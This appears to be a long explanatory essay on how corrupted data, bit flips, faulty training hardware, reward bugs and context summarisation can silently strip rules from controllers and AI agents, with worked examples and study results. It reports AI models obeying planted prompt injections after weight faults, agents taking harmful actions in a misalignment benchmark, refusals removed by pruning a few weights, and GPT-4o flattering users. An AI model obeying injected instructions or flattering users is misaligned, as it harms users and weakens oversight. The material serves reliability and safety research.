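An uncommanded dive by a computer-controlled airliner can have causes other than a bit flip. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, pitched down at 37,000 feet, injuring more than 100 people. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the dive to one of the three units that supply the flight computers with air and motion data. Two minutes after this unit began sending intermittent false values, or spikes, the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, by commanding the nose down.

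The computers' method of processing these readings generally worked well. But according to a passage of the report quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, the method could not handle multiple spikes from the same unit 1.2 seconds apart. This was a limitation of the approved design, not corruption, and Airbus later redesigned the method.

It is less clear why the data unit sent false values. SIDC writes that the Australian investigators considered a single event upset extremely unlikely. But Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that they never determined the trigger and concluded only that it was probably a "rare type of internal or external trigger event", which does not obviously exclude radiation. The firm finding is the design limitation, which would have allowed the dive whatever caused the spikes.

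The same caution applies to the A320. Even if investigators confirm that a particle flipped a bit on flight 1230, they will still have to explain why one wrong value could move the elevators, since duplicated flight computers exist partly to prevent that.

### Shared features and unknown rates

In the three cases with a published explanation, the weakness did no harm until another event triggered it. The trigger was a command that turned an array too far for Mars Global Surveyor, a faulty antenna for Mariner 1, and two spikes with a particular spacing for flight 72. The switchover on flight 1230 may also have been a trigger, though the investigators have not said so. In each of the three explained cases, the controller kept issuing commands and did not appear to have stopped working, and some of those commands were reasonable given its data.

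These reports cannot show how often parameters become corrupted, because investigators open a case when people are hurt or a spacecraft disappears. Five of the eight flips in the motor example would never produce a report, and an engineer who finds a wrong parameter before it does harm may correct it without reporting it. It is also unknown how many parameter uploads to spacecraft went to a wrong address without consequences.

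Of the four cases, only Flight 72 comes with a figure for total operating time. The Australian report describes it as the only known case in which the design limitation led to a pitch-down, in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. With only one event, the rate is very uncertain, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one such dive in 5 million hours to one in a billion. Investigators also made the calculation because a dive had occurred, which tends to inflate the estimate. The rate covers one design flaw in one family of aircraft, not corrupted data in general.

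Radiation rates alone aren't enough to estimate how often critical values in a controller are corrupted. SIDC cites an estimate that upsets in aircraft memory could reach about 60 per hour per gigabyte at the peak of the November 2025 storm. An eight-bit limit occupies one byte, a billionth of a gigabyte. At that rate, an unprotected limit would suffer a flip about once in 17 million hours, and only one flip in eight would disable the motor's shutdown. But a real controller holds many values, and the risk depends on how many of them are critical and how well the design protects them. The estimate also covers only memory upsets in an exceptional storm, so it excludes other causes of corruption, such as the upload that led to the loss of Mars Global Surveyor.

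Daniels suspects that upsets are quite common at cruising altitude and that most designs withstand them. He thinks the A320 event hints at this because it came so soon after the software update, but one event is weak evidence, especially while its cause is unconfirmed. Daniels writes that he would like to know how often upsets have occurred in practice, and better evidence may already exist. When he worked on the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 in the early 2000s, his team had it count every corruption it found in its critical data and store the total in permanent memory. Counts like these, collected across a fleet along with its flying hours, would include the harmless errors that accident reports leave out.

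## Bit errors in the weights of a neural network

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the totals to the next layer. A rule exists only as a pattern in the network's final outputs, so it has no address where an engineer could read it out and compare it with the approved version, as they can with each limit in a spacecraft's parameter table.

Suppose a single artificial neuron decides whether to delete a message, following the archive rule exactly. It adds 1 if the message is over a year old, adds 1 if the owner has approved, subtracts 2 if the message is under legal hold, and always subtracts 1.5. It deletes the message if the total is above zero. An old, approved message with no hold scores 0.5 and is deleted. The same message under hold scores −1.5 and is kept. An old message with neither approval nor a hold scores −0.5 and is also kept.

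If the −2 turns into 0, the neuron loses the hold clause, so it deletes old, approved messages that are under hold but treats all other messages as before. If the −2 turns into +2, a legal hold becomes a reason to delete, and the neuron deletes even new, unapproved messages that are under hold.

Each weight in this neuron stands for one condition. In a language model, a clause shares billions of weights with everything else the model has learned, so it isn't stored as a separate sentence that could be deleted. When such a model loses a clause, one behaviour changes while the others stay roughly the same.

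### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many language models keep their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The first bit is the sign. The next eight are the exponent, which picks a power of two, and the last seven are the fraction, which places the number between that power of two and the next. For a weight of 0.5, some of the possible flips are:

| Bit that flips | Stored pattern | New weight |
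|---|---|---:|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | about 0.504 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

If a single bit flips in a weight of 0.5 stored in the 16-bit bfloat16 format, the effect depends on which bit it is. Seven of the 16 possible flips change the fraction and raise the weight to 0.75 at most. Six flips in the exponent shrink it to a quarter of its size or less, which weakens or removes one connection among billions. One flip doubles the weight, and one reverses its sign. The remaining flip, in the top exponent bit, raises the weight to about 1.7 × 10^38.

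Any weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit, and nearly all the weights in a language model are that small, so almost every weight has one bit that can do this. The −2 in the toy neuron is an exception because its top exponent bit is 1. Flipping that bit changes the weight to zero, which could remove the hold clause.

When the network adds other values to an enormous number, they barely change the result. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the effects of one such number in a graphics processor. A bit flip changed an intermediate value from about 0.2 to about 6.8 × 10³⁷, later steps multiplied other values by it, and the model produced a wrong output without any warning. The processor was using 32-bit numbers, which have eight exponent bits, as bfloat16 numbers do.

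Other formats limit the damage. The same flip in float16, a 16-bit format with only five exponent bits, would turn 0.5 into 32,768. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, and no flip can take it outside them. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found that models recovered best from flips in integers, then in float16, then in 32-bit numbers, and worst in bfloat16, as expected from this arithmetic. They also tested each bit position separately in float16, using intermediate results instead of weights. On a set of yes/no questions that Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini normally gets right 84 per cent of the time, flips in the top exponent bit cut its accuracy to 63 per cent. Flips in any other position left it above 80 per cent.

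### Harmless, obvious and silent faults

These studies use fault injection, which means introducing a fault on purpose and measuring the effect. Most imitate soft errors, temporary hardware faults that flip bits without damaging the device. This section covers only faults in trained models, not hardware errors during training, which can alter what the model learns.

Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the instructions that a graphics processor was executing while it ran six small models, the largest with 3.2 billion weights. With one fault per run, 22 per cent of runs crashed or gave a different output from a fault-free run. With eight faults per run, the share rose to 86 per cent. Crashes increasingly outnumbered different outputs as the number of faults rose, probably because a run that crashes cannot finish with a wrong answer.

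Silent errors were rare in their single-fault runs. A separate set of 3,000 runs per model produced 200, about one run in 90 if that count covers all six models. Some of the 200 may have been harmless rewordings, because their definition includes a difference of even one token (a word or piece of a word). But when the fault hit the top exponent bit, the share of silent errors reached 23 to 24 per cent on the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models.

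Damaged weights do not cause such a high share of crashes. Most of those crashes happened because the flipped bit was part of a memory address, and the program then tried to read or write somewhere it was not allowed to. A weight is only a number to multiply by, so if one is wrong, the program usually keeps running and the model computes with the wrong number.

Huang and colleagues flipped bits in weights, one at a time, in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights each, and tested the models on 13 sets of tasks. Averaged over the three models, weight faults lowered scores on multiple-choice questions by at most 2 percentage points. The largest drop was 5 points, on a programming test. Flipping two bits in the same weight was slightly worse than flipping one, and lowered Phi's average score over all 13 sets from 64.0 to 61.9 per cent. A mixture-of-experts version of Phi, which uses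 only some of its parts for each input, withstood weight faults better because many of them landed in parts it was not using.

A small average loss of accuracy can hide a few severe failures. If 96 faults in 100 did nothing and the other four left a model guessing among four options, its accuracy would fall from 76 to 74 per cent, about what Huang and colleagues measured on one of their tests. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern in OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit integer weights. In most of 500 trials with random bit flips, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed close to normal. In 26 trials, or 5.2 per cent, perplexity passed 100, the study's threshold for catastrophic failure, and the highest value was 6,442. Each trial flipped three bits in every 10,000, which could mean as many as 300,000 flips, but follow-up tests found single bits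 that could cause such a collapse on their own.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, looked at what the failures read like. They flipped bits at random in the weights of models that solve competition mathematics or write code, at rates from one bit in a trillion to one in 10,000, and sorted the corrupted answers into four types:

- strings of meaningless or repeated tokens
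- grammatical text that drifts between languages
- coherent text with faulty reasoning, such as a contradiction or a wrong derivation
- answers that stop before they are finished

At low error rates, faulty reasoning was the most common type of failure. In mathematics, language drift and unfinished answers appeared as the rate rose, and meaningless tokens were the most common failure at the highest rates. The change was abrupt in code. Up to one flipped bit per billion, most of the corrupted programs were coherent but wrong. Above that rate, all of them were gibberish.

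At a rate of one flipped bit per billion, a model with 7 billion bfloat16 weights would contain about 110 flipped bits, of which seven on average would be top exponent bits. The integer model in *Rotated Robustness* usually stayed near normal at a rate 300,000 times as high. The two studies used different models and measures, but the bounded integer format probably explains much of the gap.

Real error rates are mostly at the low end of this range. Wen and colleagues cite typical figures of one in a trillion to one in 100 billion for the error-corrected memory in data centres. At those rates, the same model would have about one flipped bit or none. Faults in such a machine are therefore more likely to produce a plausible wrong answer than nonsense. It is less clear how often they do no harm, because the study classifies corrupted answers and does not report the share of harmless runs.

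### What a damaged model loses first

Random damage doesn't reduce all of a model's abilities equally. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, switching off neurons, and removing whole layers. The other three were standard methods for shrinking a model. They measured how 16 short-answer abilities declined as the damage grew. None of the methods involved flipping bits, but the experiment addresses much the same question of which abilities fail first when many weights are slightly or badly wrong.

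The order in which abilities failed hardly depended on the kind of random damage. Within one model, the orders under two kinds of damage had a median correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Abilities failed sooner when the intact model had a smaller margin between the right answer and the best wrong one. The ability to name the capitals of well-known countries lasted longest. Arithmetic became more fragile with each extra number to add.

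Of the facts the intact model knew, damaged models lost those with rare answers before those with common ones. Their mistakes also tended toward common answers. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually chose a city that appears more often in text than the correct one. The wrong answers were still short and well formed. At moderate damage, only 0.2 per cent of the errors in plain answers broke the requested format.

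Wang and Bagci did not test rules or safety behaviour. If rules are lost in the same order as facts, an exception that seldom came up in training would be lost before the general rule it qualifies, which would be a concern in a controller. But the finding may not extend to rules, because Wang and Bagci found that the order did not hold reliably for longer tasks such as step-by-step reasoning, writing code and following detailed instructions, which are closer to what agents do.

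### Agents that run on a damaged model

An agent calls its model repeatedly, so one bad weight can affect every step. It also receives the results of its actions, so it may detect a mistake. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested the effect of such faults in 6,814 agent runs. More than 2,400 runs had no faults. In each of the others, over 4,300, they flipped two bits of one randomly chosen weight and left the damage in place until the run ended. They chose two bits because the error correction in modern graphics processors can repair one. They left the agent's software, tools and simulated environment intact.

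The 218 tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, a model turns a request into commands for smart-home devices in a single step. In AgentDojo, an agent uses tools to carry out a user's task, and some of the material it reads contains prompt injections, which are instructions planted to make it do something else. In Agentic Misalignment, an agent has to make consequential decisions by itself and may choose a harmful action. Rubey and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on all three and compared it with Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B on the last two.

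They counted two kinds of visible breakdown on AgentDojo. In a "token storm", the model repeats a single token until it reaches its length limit. In a malformed tool call, the agent tries to use a tool but gets the format wrong. The last two rows of the table show harmful behaviour on Agentic Misalignment, and the other rows show results on AgentDojo. Arrows show the change from clean runs to faulty ones.

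| Result | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Granite4.1-30B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Token storms | 11.3% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Task completed despite a token storm | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Malformed tool calls | 11.0% | 61.4% | 2.3% |
| Task completed despite a malformed call | 24.4% | 25.9% | 3.3% |
| User's task completed, all runs | 56.0% → 52.3% | 51.0% → 57.0% | 32.0% → 28.4% |
| Prompt injection succeeded | 32.7% → 32.5% | 2.6% → 3.0% | 51.3% → 49.7% |
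| Agent took a harmful action | 33.3% → 42.2% | 5.6% → 3.4% | 5.6% → 4.5% |
| Classifier judged behaviour harmful | 38.9% → 46.7% | 11.1% → 6.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

No agent recovered from a token storm, partly because AgentDojo's harness counts a turn without a valid action as no progress and ends the run. Agents that made a malformed call had another turn. Some noticed that the change they wanted had not happened and tried again, while others checked their call against the tool's specification and corrected it. Such repairs may work because the damage often affects only the format of a call. In Wang and Bagci's tests of tool use, 68 per cent of the errors caused by damage were format errors, and in 77 per cent of those the model had picked the right function and arguments.

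The 61.4 per cent figure for Qwen3.8 is hard to interpret. The paper does not give the rate of malformed calls in clean runs, so it is unclear how many the faults caused. It also describes the percentages once as a share of runs and once as a share of tool calls. Qwen3.8 completed more tasks with faults than without, so it may make many malformed calls even in clean runs.

Faults also cost money by making outputs longer. On HomeBench, they cut accuracy only from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent, but the average output grew by 51 per cent, from 1,656 tokens to 2,505. Across all three benchmarks, output grew by 38 per cent, and runs with token storms produced 96 per cent of the extra tokens. An operator who tracked output length would have caught these faults easily.

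Other faults were less conspicuous. Rubey and colleagues describe runs in which the agent wrote fluently and issued valid commands but misread a number, changed a transaction without justification, or escalated a problem to the wrong place. They give examples of these errors but no count, so they don't report the figure most relevant to partial corruption, which is the share of faults that change what an agent does while it appears to work normally.

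### One fault that weakened one safeguard

Averaged over many random faults, the success rate of prompt injections changed by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the model. To exclude runs that had broken down, Rubey and colleagues counted only pairs of clean and faulty runs in which the agent completed the user's task correctly and saw the injected text.

They then flipped two bits in Qwen3.6-27B that had previously caused an agent to obey an injection, and ran the damaged model on every AgentDojo task. Injections succeeded 43 per cent of the time, up from 31, and the agent completed 58 per cent of its users' tasks, up from 56. In the tasks set in the messaging program Slack, the success rate of injections rose from 57 to 92 per cent.

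This result is the closest in the study to a lost clause. The agent did its job as well as before, or slightly better, but it was worse at ignoring instructions from people with no authority to give them. A test of task completion alone would not have detected the change.

The researchers picked this fault because it had already done harm, so it shows that two flipped bits can have such an effect, but not how often they do. Taking the result from the worst-affected group of tasks also tends to exaggerate the effect, although a jump of 35 points would be hard to explain by chance alone.

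With faults, the rate of harmful actions rose from 33 to 42 per cent in Qwen3.6 and fell slightly in the other two models. If each of the Qwen3.6 figures came from 100 independent runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Rubey and colleagues write that more rigorous statistics are needed to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs. The rise in Qwen3.6 is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it doesn't yet establish that random faults make agents more harmful.

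### Safety behaviour in a small share of the weights

A fault could more easily weaken one safeguard without affecting anything else if that safeguard depended on a small part of the network. In early 2024, Wei, Huang and colleagues studied two versions of Llama 2 Chat, with 7 and 13 billion weights, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They found that about 3 per cent of the weights mattered for refusing harmful requests but mattered little for anything else.

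Without those weights, the share of 100 harmful requests that got past the models' refusals rose from zero to over 90 per cent, while average accuracy on six ordinary language tests stayed mostly the same. The measure of refusal was crude because it counted any reply without typical refusal phrases as compliance. Nonsense would also have counted, but the models' accuracy on the language tests makes it unlikely that this explains much of the rise.

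Wei and colleagues removed about 200 million weights together, 3 per cent of the model's 7 billion. A random fault in one weight would have about a 3 per cent chance of falling in that group, and would leave almost all of the group intact. Their experiment explains how a network can lose its refusals and keep its other abilities, but it doesn't imply that a stray bit flip is likely to cause this. In Rubey and colleagues' runs, the average for prompt injection barely changed, which fits that reading, though resisting an injection is different from refusing a harmful request, and the models are about three years newer.

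Their replayed fault is harder to reconcile with it, because it involved a single weight. One possible explanation is that an extremely large weight disrupts every computation downstream of it, so it could disable a safeguard without belonging to any special group. Rubey and colleagues do not report which bits flipped, so this is a guess.

It takes far fewer bit errors to damage a network when someone chooses them deliberately than when they occur at random. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) report cases in which one bit was enough to push a language model's accuracy below the level of guessing.

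Wei and colleagues tried holding the small group of safety weights fixed while they trained the models further on other data, but this helped only when the further training was slight. With more training, the models complied with harmful requests again, even though the protected weights had not changed. The researchers suspect that the training had created new routes around the old safeguard. An engineer who compared only those weights with a reference copy would have missed the failure.

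## Corruption of the reward or the arithmetic during training

A reference copy of a network's weights includes any errors introduced during training. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the software works out how a slight change in each weight would affect a score, then moves each weight a little in the direction that improves it. If the score is wrong, or a processor gets the arithmetic wrong, the error goes into the weights and every later step builds on it. The developers then test the finished model, approve it and make their reference copy from it. Comparing the model with that copy won't reveal the error, because both contain it. There is no correct version to restore, so the developers have to repeat the training without the fault.

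A wrong score can affect training more than an occasional arithmetic error, because it can push every training step in the same direction. Suppose a programming mistake turns the archive agent's 10-point penalty for deleting a held message into a 10-point bonus. When the penalty was only missing, the agent deleted 5 held messages. With the bonus, its highest-scoring plan is to delete all 40 of the old messages under hold. These include the 35 the owner never approved, because the bonus cancels the penalty for deleting without approval and leaves the 1 point for the deletion. The plan scores 135 under the corrupted objective but −665 under the original.

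### A reversed reward at OpenAI

OpenAI made a mistake of this kind in 2019, while training the language model GPT-2 to write text that people preferred. The model had 774 million weights (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, 2019). In one task, it had to continue a passage in a positive tone. People compared samples of its writing, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and training rewarded the model for text that this network rated highly.

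*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports that a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people liked least. Because the instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

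The text stayed fluent because the bug reversed two signs. For a text *y* written in response to a prompt *x*, the training reward was

> R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

Here *r* is the predicted rating, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, and ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gave to it. The second term, the KL penalty, lowers the reward when the model makes a text much more likely than the original model did, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

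Reversing the whole reward gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which would reward the model for low ratings and for text to which the original GPT-2 assigned low probability, most of which is nonsense. Reversing the sign of the penalty inside the reward as well gives −(r + β log(π/ρ)), or −r − β log(π/ρ). The two reversals cancel in the penalty, so it works normally, but only one applies to the rating, so the effect is the same as reversing only *r*. This reading fits the researchers' remark that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text.

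The following example has three possible replies, and β is 1. The last three columns show how often the model gives each reply once training has maximised the reward.

| Reply | Original model | Rating | Correct reward | Whole reward reversed | Penalty reversed too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Friendly | 50% | +2 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Hostile | 49.9% | −2 | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | 0 | under 0.1% | 100% | under 0.1% |

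When the whole reward is reversed, a model that always writes gibberish receives a reward of 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), while one that is always hostile receives 2.7.

An engineer could have found OpenAI's bug by comparing the reward code with its previous version, but not by checking the saved weights. The reward also had a specification fault, which is a flaw in the approved design. In the summarising tasks, OpenAI had asked people only to ensure accuracy, but they preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, so the models learned to copy.

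*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published by OpenAI in May 2025, describes a subtler problem. An update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check, and it withdrew the update within days. Its engineers had added the new reward on purpose, so this was not corruption, but the effect was much like that of a penalty that has become too small.

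### What a learner can do about a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses how well a learner can cope by itself when its reward may be wrong. In its model, each state of the world has a true reward, which a corruption function converts into the reward the learner observes. The two are equal in uncorrupted states, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The paper measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the learner gets than it would under the best possible policy.

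Their impossibility result shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, no learner can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy. Suppose a learner observes a reward of 1 in room A and 0 in room B. Both readings may be accurate, or the channel may swap 0 and 1. The learner sees the same numbers either way, so whatever it gains by choosing A in one case it loses in the other. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it loses half a point per step on average in both cases, and no other strategy has a better worst case. GPT-2 was in much the same position, because the reward was its only evidence of what people wanted.

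A learner can do better if it can assume that the reward channel is accurate in most states, with at most *q* of *N* states corrupt. An ordinary learner may still fail badly, because it looks for the highest observed reward, which may be in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues propose quantilisation, in which the learner chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ. They assume that the learner can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common enough that, for every δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more.

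The learner's expected true reward is then at least δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)N)). A higher threshold selects better states but leaves fewer of them, so the corrupt ones make up a larger share. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the average regret to 1 − (1 − √(q/N))². With one corrupt state in 100, the threshold is 0.9 and the learner loses at most 0.19 per step on average. With four, it loses at most 0.36.

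Their other remedy is to let the learner find out about a state without visiting it. If it gets reports on each state from at least 2*q* + 1 different states, and no more than *q* of those source states are corrupt, the majority is always right. One report from a state known to be safe is also enough.

Neither remedy would have helped against OpenAI's bug, which reversed every reward, including any that three graders had agreed on.

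### Faulty processors

Training a large model can occupy thousands of processors for months, so silent data corruption has many chances to occur. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that one such event occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. It also cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3.

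Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks because of silent data corruption, and paired each with a healthy one. They trained the same model on both machines in each pair, using software that fixed the order of every calculation. Healthy machines therefore produced identical results, so any difference had to come from the fault.

Most of the errors were small. In one experiment, the researchers reset the faulty machine's weights to the healthy ones after every step. The error in the gradient, which training uses to update the weights, never exceeded 5.1 per cent of the gradient's size. Without the resets, the weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from the healthy ones. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, still stayed almost identical to that on the healthy machines.

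One machine made no errors until step 450 and then began to drift quickly. Most of the machines drifted at similar rates, although some made errors millions of times more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly puts training on a different path, and that the shape of the optimization problem then makes the paths diverge.

The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. On a set called CosmosQA, the answers from these models typically differed from those of the healthy machine's model on about 5 per cent of questions. Training on a healthy machine with the data in a different order changed slightly more answers, 6.7 per cent. But on one faulty machine the loss rose sharply near the end of training, and the finished model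 got every CosmosQA question wrong. The same machine produced normal models for two other sets.

These experiments exaggerate the influence of a single faulty machine because that machine did all the training. In a large run, it would supply only a small part of each update. But the runs were short and the models small by industry standards, which the researchers think may be why they saw no sudden jumps in loss during pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from text.

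### Fault rates and detection at ByteDance

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks calculations during training on the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In 35 million GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour is one GPU-hour), AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty processors. That is about one incident in 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days for a job on 10,000 processors, which is close to Google's estimate. Only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure. The number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to 5 in the second, as ByteDance removed faulty processors.

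AEGIS uses two kinds of check. The first is a checksum for matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the training time. For example, multiplying the row (2, 3) by a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2) gives (17, 14), which adds up to 31. The matrix's row sums, 5 and 7, give the same total, because 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. If a bit flip changes the 14 to 46, the first total becomes 63 and no longer matches the second.

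Ma and colleagues had tried such checksums and found them unreliable. In bfloat16, rounding alone makes the two totals differ, which can hide a real fault. But the processors add up products as 32-bit numbers before rounding the result, so AEGIS takes its checksum from those more precise sums.

The second check uses calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, the software throws away many intermediate results and calculates them again later. AEGIS compares compact fingerprints of the original and recalculated results, which should be identical. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it covers more kinds of calculation and partly because ByteDance ran the checksums on only a sample. AEGIS confirms suspected errors mostly while processors are idle, and the whole system slowed training by 0.86 per cent. After a confirmed error, training can restart from an earlier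 saved state.

Every incident came from a processor that repeated its error, so the causes were hardware defects rather than stray particles like the one Airbus suspected. In one incident, a single bit of a stored number changed without triggering the memory's error correction.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective processors from ByteDance's production clusters. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40 per cent appeared around a year after deployment. When the processors repeated the work that had exposed their defects, some gave a wrong result every time, while the lowest error rate was about one in 100 million repeats.

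The SDCHunter system starts when engineers notice a symptom such as a jump in the loss. It restores a saved state, divides the cluster into two halves that repeat the same training steps, and compares fingerprints of their results. A mismatch narrows the search to a group of processors, and a finer comparison identifies the faulty one. SDCHunter had found 40 defective processors by the time the paper was submitted, and its overhead was below 4 per cent. The SDCHunter paper does not give the size of the fleet, so readers cannot calculate a fault rate.

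Both systems did far better than standard tests:

| Study | Method | Share of faulty machines or processors found |
|---|---|---:|
| Lei and colleagues | Vendor's diagnostic tests | 2 of 8 |
| Lei and colleagues | AEGIS | 8 of 8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Watching the loss and gradient size | 25% |
| Zheng and colleagues | SDCHunter | 100% |

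The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because both comparisons included only machines already found to be faulty. Nobody knows how many other faulty machines remain undiscovered. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately introduced faults, SDCHunter found 91 per cent of them. SDCHunter also works only after a symptom appears, and 15 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS found had caused no visible failure.

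### Repeating a suspicious step

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. In tests on the smallest model, faults changed the final weights wherever they occurred, often without affecting the loss. Faults in the backward pass, the part of each training step that calculates the gradient, caused most of the harm.

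Gradient clipping, a common safety measure, made one kind of fault worse. Training software usually multiplies any gradient larger than a set limit by the limit divided by the gradient's size. If a fault makes the size infinite, that factor is zero and the software discards the whole gradient. In a distributed run, where processors combine their gradients, one faulty processor could waste the work of thousands of others.

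Altenbernd and colleagues' detector looks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates, and when it finds one, the software repeats the step. With a fault about every 100 steps, the smallest model ended a 10,000-step run with a loss of 3.61 instead of 3.50, which put it 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind. Repeating suspicious steps brought the loss back to 3.50, and the detector slowed training by about 1 per cent. But the researchers switched off the faults during the repeats, so they did not test a processor that fails twice in a row. They also used far higher fault rates than real clusters have.

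Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into different parts of small language models in *TrainSDC* and found that a jump in loss is a poor guide to lasting damage. A model's attention mechanism compares "queries" with "keys" to determine which earlier words matter. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end of training. Faults in several other parts caused large jumps that later training mostly repaired.

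TrainSDC therefore calculates the queries and keys twice. It protects gradients by multiplying them by 2¹⁵ during the backward pass and dividing them by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights. The scaling sets more of their exponent bits to 1, so a bit flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it, and shrinking does less harm.

The method slowed training by 1.65 per cent on a Llama model with a billion weights and by 6.76 per cent on a smaller Qwen model. Xia and colleagues also tested the detector from Altenbernd's group and found that it slowed training by 11 to 12 per cent, not 1 per cent, so the slowdown from these methods seems to depend heavily on the model and the implementation.

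### Effects on goals and rules

None of these hardware studies measured whether a fault changed a model's goals or its ability to follow rules. The experiments measured loss, differences between weights, agreement on the next token, and accuracy on questions with known answers. The two ByteDance papers count incidents and defective processors, but don't test how the affected models behaved afterward.

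The comparison with reordered training data is some evidence that scattered errors do not push a model in any particular direction. But it used only multiple-choice questions, and two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether they follow a rarely used exception. The controlled experiments also did not include training on rewards, where a faulty processor could miscalculate the reward itself.

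Ma and colleagues' method could fill much of this gap. Researchers would fine-tune the same model on healthy and faulty machines to follow rules with exceptions, then count how often each version breaks the rules. They would also need several healthy runs with the data in different orders, to measure how much rule-following varies without a faulty processor.

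## Rules lost when an agent's context is summarised

An agent can lose a rule even when its hardware and software work as intended, because compaction is designed to discard most of the agent's context.

### How compaction works

Harnesses usually compact the history when it fills 90 to 95 per cent of the context window (the most text a model can take in at once), according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Some compact much sooner because models become less accurate as their context grows. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's advice to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work.

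The harness then sends the history to a model, usually the one that runs the agent, with instructions to summarise it. Anthropic's standard wording, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, asks for anything that would help the model keep making progress on the task, including the state of the work and the next steps, but does not mention the user's rules.

The summary then replaces the history. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 100,000 tokens of history typically shrank to a few hundred. When the history was ten times as long, the length of the summaries changed by only −16 to +28 per cent. In a long session, a summary of about the same length therefore has to cover more material, which leaves less room for each instruction.

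The agent continues from the summary. When the context fills up again, the harness summarises that summary and the work done since. If the first summary left out a rule, the second can't contain it unless the user repeats the rule or the agent comes across it again, for example in a file.

### Why the goal survives and the limits do not

Suppose the archive agent has reviewed 2,300 of 4,000 messages when compaction starts. The summary might read:

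> Goal: delete archived mail that is over a year old and that the owner has approved for deletion. Progress: 2,300 of 4,000 messages reviewed, 610 deleted. Next step: continue from message 2,301.

All of this is true, and the agent could go straight back to work. But the summary doesn't mention legal holds.

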